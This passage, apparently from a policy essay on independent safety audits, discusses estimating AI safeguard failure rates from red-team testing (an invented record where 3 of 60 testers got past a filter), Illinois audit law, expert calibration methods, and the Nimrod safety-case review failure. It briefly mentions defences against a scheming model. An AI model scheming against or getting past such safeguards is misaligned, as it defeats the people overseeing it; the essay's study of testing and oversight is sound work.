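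| Developer's evidence | 300 attacks recorded last year and replayed, all blocked |
| Assessor's evidence | 60 skilled testers with 20 hours each, of whom 3 succeeded |
| Assessed failure rate | 1 in 20 (95% range: about 1 in 100 to 1 in 7) |
| Ratio of assessed to claimed | 5 (range 1 to 14) |
| Outside the estimate | Attackers who share methods, work for months or steal the model |
| What would change it | More test results, a newly published attack, or a new version of the model or filter |

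By the 3/p rule, 300 blocked attacks support the developer's claim of a failure rate below 1 in 100, but the attacks were old and the developer may have built the filter to stop them. The assessor's 60 testers could invent new attacks, and three of them succeeded. If the claim were right, the chance of three or more successes would be only about 2%, so the claim is doubtful but not impossible. If another 240 testers all failed, the total would be 3 successes in 300 and the estimate would fall to the claimed 1 in 100.

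The entry for conditions prevents a misunderstanding about what the rate measures. Suppose a filter misses 1 harmful request in 10,000 and an attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.095,

or nearly 10%. A developer could truthfully advertise a filter that stops 99.99% of requests while an assessor reported that it fails against one attacker in ten. As with the Patriot, the answer depends on the denominator.

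The ratio measures how far the developer overstated its case, not how safe its system is. A company that claims to stop half of attackers, and does, has a ratio of 1, but a company that claims a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and achieves 1 in 1,000 has a much better safeguard despite its ratio of 10. The record therefore needs the claimed and achieved rates as well as the ratio.

None of the American laws requires a record like this. Illinois could come close to requiring one by making developers state a failure rate for each major safeguard, along with the conditions under which it applies, and letting the auditor test that rate.

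### Secrecy and the supply of assessors

Developers worry that assessments will expose trade secrets or help attackers. Illinois lawmakers amended SB 315 after Anthropic and others raised concerns, and the changes included rules for protecting proprietary information, according to the radio station Rewind 93.5. Developers can redact the published report if they describe what kind of information they removed and why. A record like the one above also reveals little sensitive information, since it reports how many testers succeeded but not how they did it.

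The Illinois law probably protects secrets too well, because it entitles the state's own regulators to see only the redacted audit report. The Pentagon's missile testers, by contrast, put their fuller findings in a classified report. Illinois regulators could read the full audit under the same security rules as the auditor, without making it public.

Another objection is that too few people can do the work. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature. She said the field lacks objective standards for judging an auditor's quality and warned that a register would encourage questionable audits. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, a supporter, compared AI audits with audited financial statements, which he said businesses could not work without. Citizen Portal reports both views. Bennett's point answers the comparison well, since accountants have long-established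 rules to audit against. It is a weaker argument against registration, which at least makes auditors disclose their standards.

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start date leaves about a year and a half to build expertise. The number of people needed may be fairly small. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, so 40 reviews of that size a year would occupy about 13 people. Tests need more labour, and the 60 testers in the invented record worked 1,200 hours. The shortage is of people who know these systems well and do not work for the companies that build them. Strict independence rules make this shortage worse, which is a reason to pay assessors well but not to drop the rules.

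### Estimates that go out of date or look too exact

Developers change their models and filters far more often than once a year, so a yearly audit may describe a system that no longer exists. This is less of a problem for audits of a company's procedures, which change more slowly than its models. But an estimate of a system's effectiveness has to expire when the system changes substantially.

Assessors need not repeat all their work after every update. A quick check can catch a broken safeguard, though not a slightly weaker one. Suppose the filter in the invented record originally let 5% of attackers through and an update raised this to 50%. If ten new testers tried the filter, three or more would succeed about 95% of the time, compared with about 1% of the time if nothing had changed. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take about 150 testers.

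The last common objection is false precision. A published figure of 1 in 20 may look like a property of the filter when it depends on 60 particular people and the attacks they thought of. Stating a range does not fully solve this. The *Reactor Safety Study* gave a range, and its reviewers were certain that it was too narrow. The range in the invented record has the same weakness, since it covers only chance variation among similar testers.

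Leaving numbers out of an assessment hides the uncertainty without reducing it, as when METR and Anthropic agreed that a risk was "very low". A figure published with its conditions and evidence is easier to challenge, and another team can repeat the test. This argument for giving figures is strong for filters, which testers can attack hundreds of times, but weak for defences against a scheming model, because nobody has a realistic series of trials to count. An assessor of those defences should publish the argument and its weakest steps, and give a probability only as a personal judgement.

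## How accurate experts and reviewers have proved

An assessor's figure deserves more trust if similar figures have usually turned out right. People are well calibrated if the things they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. Nobody can check this directly for estimates about missile shields or emergency cooling, because the events these systems guard against are too rare. Researchers have instead tested experts on questions with known answers, and compared their judgements of repairs with later fault records. Inquiries after accidents have also shown how carefully reviewers did their work.

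### Cooke's method

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to test experts before relying on them. The analyst mixes the real questions with control questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives a middle value and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time.

With 20 control questions, about 2 true values should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's ranges. By chance, 4 or more would fall outside about 13% of the time, but 11 or more would do so less than once in a million. An expert with 11 outside is therefore overconfident, with ranges that are much too narrow.

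Cooke's score also uses the middle values. Each true value falls below the range, in its lower part, in its upper part or above it, and the expected numbers out of 20 are 1, 9, 9 and 1. If sᵢ is the share that falls in each place and pᵢ the expected share, the mismatch is

I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ).

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. For N questions, analysts compare 2NI with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and analysts can give zero weight to anyone whose calibration score is too low. The experts in this table are hypothetical.

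| Expert | Below, lower part, upper part, above | Calibration score | Information score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 65% |
| B | 2, 8, 7, 3 | 0.27 | 1 | 35% |
| C | 5, 4, 5, 6 | 0.00001 | 2 | Almost 0 |

C gives the narrowest ranges and would get a third of the weight in an equal average, but gets almost none here. The difference between A and B means much less. A well-calibrated expert would score 0.27 or lower about a quarter of the time, so B may be as good as A but unlucky.

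In *Fifteen years of expert judgement at TUDelft* (2008), Goossens, Cooke and colleagues count more than 800 experts and 80,000 answers in the Delft team's studies, on subjects from nuclear accidents and volcanoes to falls from ladders. A study typically took between one person-month and one person-year.

### Does weighting beat a plain average?

The argument for weighting experts' judgments is that experts differ in quality. Goossens and colleagues cite a 1999 review by Clemen and Winkler, which found that a group tends to do better than its average member but that its best member often does better still. However, Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, cite Clemen's earlier review of twenty years of research, which concluded that an equally weighted average is often the best way to combine forecasts. Both findings can be true, because people usually learn who the best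 expert was only afterwards, and Cooke's control questions are meant to identify that expert beforehand.

To compare weighted and equal averages fairly, the analyst has to set the weights with some of the control questions and test both averages on the rest. If the analyst uses the same questions for both, weighting will look good partly because it rewards experts who were lucky on those questions.

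Holding questions back leaves fewer for setting the weights, so luck affects the weights more. Suppose an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time. This expert has a 15% chance of missing at most 1 of 10 questions, and so of looking well calibrated, but only about a 4% chance of missing at most 2 of 20.

Bolger and Rowe argued that the control questions in Cooke's method mainly test skill at expressing uncertainty, so someone who knows little about the subject but is honest about it could outscore an overconfident specialist. Cooke replied that the weights are supposed to reward calibration, and that he saw no reason why calibration should not carry over to the real questions. Rae and Alexander noted that 25 years after Cooke introduced the method, researchers were still arguing about how well it worked.

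Cooke's reply is convincing when the control questions closely resemble the real ones, as the Delft procedure requires. For a missile shield, an analyst could base control questions on sensor measurements or the results of past tests. But no one knows how the shield would perform against a surprise attack with unfamiliar decoys, so good scores on the control questions would be little evidence that the experts' most important estimate is accurate.

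### When an expert's estimate of risk is valid

Rae and Alexander asked whether experts are better than other people at estimating the risk of major accidents. They drew on existing research from psychology, economics and forecasting rather than running their own experiment.

There is surprisingly little evidence that experts are more accurate than lay people. A review by Rowe and Wright covered eight comparisons of the two groups, but none measured which group was right. In a later experiment, insurance underwriters were only slightly better than lay people at judging death rates, although they worked with such data regularly. When nobody knows the answer until after the forecast, even this small advantage tends to disappear. Experts still give narrower ranges than lay people but are no more accurate.

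One reason is the lack of feedback, which Strigini had also stressed in his work on software. Rae and Alexander think that an engineer who puts a failure rate at 1 in 100,000 is really endorsing the design and the process behind it, and expressing that endorsement as a probability.

An expert advantage is more plausible when the experts understand the mechanism. Engineers can calculate how a loaded structure will bend or how a fire will spread, and they do best when a few physical laws from a single field determine the outcome. Rae and Alexander contrast predicting how carbon dioxide emissions will affect temperature with predicting how governments will respond to climate change. On this view, the American Physical Society panel's calculation of how far an interceptor can fly deserves more trust than anyone's estimate of the probability that North Korea has good decoys.

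Rae and Alexander concluded that the evidence does not support treating experts' risk estimates as measurements. They suggested that experts quantify risks less and describe them, and the uncertainty about them, more fully. They are right to be sceptical of very small probabilities. But most of their evidence compares experts with lay people, while a government deciding whether to buy a protective system usually has to choose between the developer's experts and independent ones. An outside expert may forecast no better than the developer's staff and still be worth consulting, because the outsider has less to gain from a favourable answer.

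### Why several experts are better than one

Rae and Alexander support asking several experts and averaging their answers. Suppose one assessor estimates that a filter lets through 10 attackers in 100, another estimates 30, and the truth is 18. Their errors are 8 and 12, or 10 on average, but the average of their estimates is 20, which is wrong by only 2. This works because the truth lies between the two estimates. If they had said 30 and 50, their errors would have been 12 and 32, or 22 on average, and the average estimate of 40 would also be wrong by 22. Averaging doesn't reduce the error when everyone errs in the same direction, as reviewers who rely on the same faulty simulation probably will.

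For rare events, the choice between mean and median can matter more than how the experts are weighted. If five experts put a failure probability at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, the mean is about 1 in 450 and the median is 1 in 10,000. The mean depends almost entirely on the most pessimistic expert's answer, which could rise to 1 in 2 without changing the median. Neither is always right, so a report should also give the individual answers. If they differ widely, nobody should put much confidence in the combined figure.

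Little evidence supports more complicated ways of combining opinions. A 2016 review found more than thirty papers on shipping accidents alone that fed experts' opinions into networks of linked probabilities. According to Rae and Alexander, most of these papers claimed the technique was more objective or less biased, but none showed that it was more accurate.

Some precautions seem to improve experts' estimates. Experts are less likely to cling to their first guess if the analyst asks for the highest and lowest plausible values before the best estimate. Practice questions with feedback reduce overconfidence. Discussion can expose mistakes in reasoning, but it can also lead a group to adopt the view of its most confident member. The evidence on splitting a problem into steps is mixed, since the analyst may split it wrongly or the experts may misunderstand which step they are judging.

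### Predicting whether repairs will work

Most research on expert judgement concerns how likely something is to go wrong, not how well a remedy will work. The closest direct test of estimates about remedies is *Predicting the Validity of Expert Judgments* (Brito and Dawson, 2020), a study of the Explorer, an unmanned submarine that travels under Arctic ice. If it fails there, its owners may lose both the vehicle and the evidence of what went wrong.

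In January 2010 five people with long experience of the vehicle and the Arctic met in Halifax, Canada. They considered 54 faults that had appeared in trials and, for each, agreed on a probability, m, that the planned repair would eliminate it. The risk calculation then multiplied the chance that a fault would cause the loss of the vehicle by 1 − m. For six missions under ice, this adjustment reduced the calculated risk of loss by 11% to 24%, which can be enough to decide whether a mission goes ahead.

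The calculation is very sensitive to errors in estimating how well good repairs work. If an unrepaired fault has a 10% chance of causing the loss of the vehicle and m, the share of that risk the repair removes, is 0.95, the remaining risk is 0.5%. If the true value of m is 0.85, the remaining risk is 1.5%, three times as high. The same is true of any protective system that people believe to be nearly perfect.

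In July 2011 almost the same panel met again and answered questions about each repair, such as whether it had been done, whether it had been tested and how much work it had taken. Brito and Dawson compared the panel's ratings and answers with the record of 20 missions, totalling about 285 hours, by two identical vehicles. Their data cover 45 of the faults, five of which came back.

| Panel's probability that the repair would work | Faults | Faults that came back |
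|---|---|---|
| 0.6 or higher | 30 | 0 |
| 0.5 or lower | 15 | 5 |

If the ratings had been unrelated to the results, all five would have been in the lower group only about 1 time in 400. The panel was therefore good at telling the sound repairs from the doubtful ones.

The accuracy of the probabilities themselves is harder to judge. Taken literally, they imply that about 13 of the 45 repairs would fail, but only five faults came back. That count doesn't establish whether the panel was too pessimistic or too optimistic, because an unrepaired fault might easily not show up in 285 hours. Brito and Dawson wrote that their experts tended to underestimate the risks, and cited a 2018 study in which Brito and Griffiths found that experts overestimate how often repairs work.

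Brito and Dawson's main finding was that predicting whether a fault would come back required both the panel's probability and the amount of effort put into the repair. They suggested that the experts had not allowed for this effort, and that teams short of time make quick fixes that leave the cause in place.

Their data also suggest a simpler explanation, that the amount of effort may mostly show whether anyone tried to repair the fault at all. According to the panel's answers, nobody had carried out any repair, planned or otherwise, for five of the 45 faults, and three of those five came back. Of the 40 faults that somebody did try to repair, only two came back. An expert judging a safeguard should estimate separately whether people will put it in place and whether it will then work. If the chances are 80% and 90%, the safeguard has a 72% chance of helping. The leaking drains at Pirbright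 are an example of a fault that nobody repaired.

The study is small, covering one type of vehicle and five recurring faults. The panel agreed on a single figure for each repair, so the study cannot show which experts were best. Mostly the same people judged the repairs before and after the missions, and knowing how the missions had gone may have influenced their later answers.

### What carries over to events nobody has seen

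The Explorer panel judged faults that had already happened. By the second meeting, 32 new faults had appeared on one of the vehicles, which the panel's ratings of the original 54 could not have covered. An expert who judges known weaknesses well may still not know how many unknown ones remain.

Experts' ability to rank known weaknesses seems to carry over best. When the Delft team studied landfill sites, specialists were reluctant to give probabilities for individual failures because there was too little field evidence, but they were willing to say which of two failures was more likely. The team asked 81 experts to make such comparisons and worked out rankings from their answers. Analysts can check whether an expert's answers are consistent. Someone who says that A is more likely than B, B than C, and C than A has contradicted himself, and random answers would produce such a circle a quarter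 of the time. Consistent answers can still be wrong, and a ranking does not show whether the most likely failure is likely enough to worry about.

Experts' overconfidence probably also carries over to unfamiliar events, and may get worse without feedback. Assessors should therefore give wider ranges for these events than feels natural. Understanding of physical mechanisms carries over as long as the same mechanism is at work.

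Experts' estimates of the absolute probability of a rare event deserve the least trust. By the 3/p rule, checking whether an expert's estimates of 1 in 10,000 are too low would take about 30,000 such estimates with no event among them. Even thousands of reactor-years of data on core melts give only a rough check on one famous estimate. The forecasters of biological risk misjudged AI in both directions on questions that researchers could answer within a year or two, so their estimates for an epidemic that has never happened deserve even less confidence.

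### The Nimrod safety case

Experts in a real review may not have studied the question, although the research on calibration assumes that they have. On 2 September 2006, a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft during a mission over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official inquiry, which reported in October 2009. He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling in the air and that a hot-air duct had ignited it, according to the executive summary reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The manufacturers had introduced the design flaws in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

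A safety case drawn up between 2001 and 2005 should have caught the danger. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the fire hazard from the duct was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified.

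QinetiQ could have discovered this by reading the reports, but according to Haddon-Cave, it signed off the work without reading any of them. It had never made its role clear, and it sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting, where its representatives asked no intelligent questions. The ministry's team also failed to read the reports carefully, and later classed the fire hazard as "Tolerable".

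QinetiQ's approval was very weak evidence, because QinetiQ had done almost nothing that could have led it to object. As with the assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, a clean result means little if the reviewer was unlikely to find a problem. Suppose that one safety case in five has a serious flaw, that a careful reviewer catches 80% of such flaws, and that sound cases always pass. If the reviewer reads only half of the cases and approves the rest unread, and outsiders do not know which were read, approval reduces the chance of a serious flaw from 20% to 13%. If the reviewer reads them all, approval reduces it to about 5%. A public body that relies on a review should therefore ask what the reviewer read and objected to, as well as what the reviewer concluded.

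### Why the reviewers did not look

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people involved therefore treated the safety case as paperwork. But British Aerospace had fitted the permanent refuelling equipment only in about 1989, so the Nimrod had flown with it for about 12 years when work on the safety case began. There was also a warning in November 2004, when the same kind of duct burst on another Nimrod.

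The inquiry also found causes higher up, in the ministry's logistics organisation, which was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years while going through repeated reorganisations. A 1998 report had already warned about the conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands on the Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought that financial targets had displaced safety as the priority, but he rejected a coroner's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety".

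In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, and apologised. The company also said that the cause of the accident would never finally be determined, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. It had some grounds for saying so, since most of the wreckage disappeared and investigators had to rely on photographs and recordings. Haddon-Cave's claim that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss is therefore not certain, but it is still likely, because the duct was already on the list of hazards and only needed to be fully assessed. The criticism of the reviewers is valid whatever caused the fire.

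### The remedies

Haddon-Cave recommended an independent authority for military airworthiness and a clearer relationship between the ministry, BAE Systems and QinetiQ. He also wanted the ministry to write its own safety cases, keep them in proportion to the danger, and call them "Risk Cases". The ministry's team had, in his words, "outsourced its thinking", and an independent adviser cannot make up for an owner who does not understand the system. That is a reason to write the cases in-house, even though doing so may seem to reduce independence.

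The government acted on much of this. In December 2009, the defence secretary told MPs about plans for a military aviation authority (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). In a later speech, Haddon-Cave said that the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations (Judiciary of England and Wales, *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*). The new name seems not to have lasted, since a British military manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, still refers to safety cases. The manual does, however, have a chapter on their pitfalls that uses the Nimrod as an example.

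Haddon-Cave (2017) told the nuclear industry that military safety cases had been too long and obscurely worded, with too little input from the people who operate the equipment, and that audits had checked only the process. A company can pass such an audit without controlling its hazards well, and the audits that Illinois requires of AI developers have the same weakness.

It is unclear how much the reforms improved reviews. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out that there is little empirical evidence of what safety cases achieve in any industry. Regulators could gather some by testing reviewers, much as Cooke tests experts. They could plant known errors in a copy of a safety case and count how many a reviewer finds. If a reviewer found 12 of 20 planted errors and 6 genuine ones, the detection rate would be 60%, which suggests about 10 genuine errors in total and 4 still undiscovered. The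 true number could be higher, because genuine errors may be harder to spot than ones somebody thought to plant. A planted error on the first page could also have exposed an adviser who had not opened the reports.
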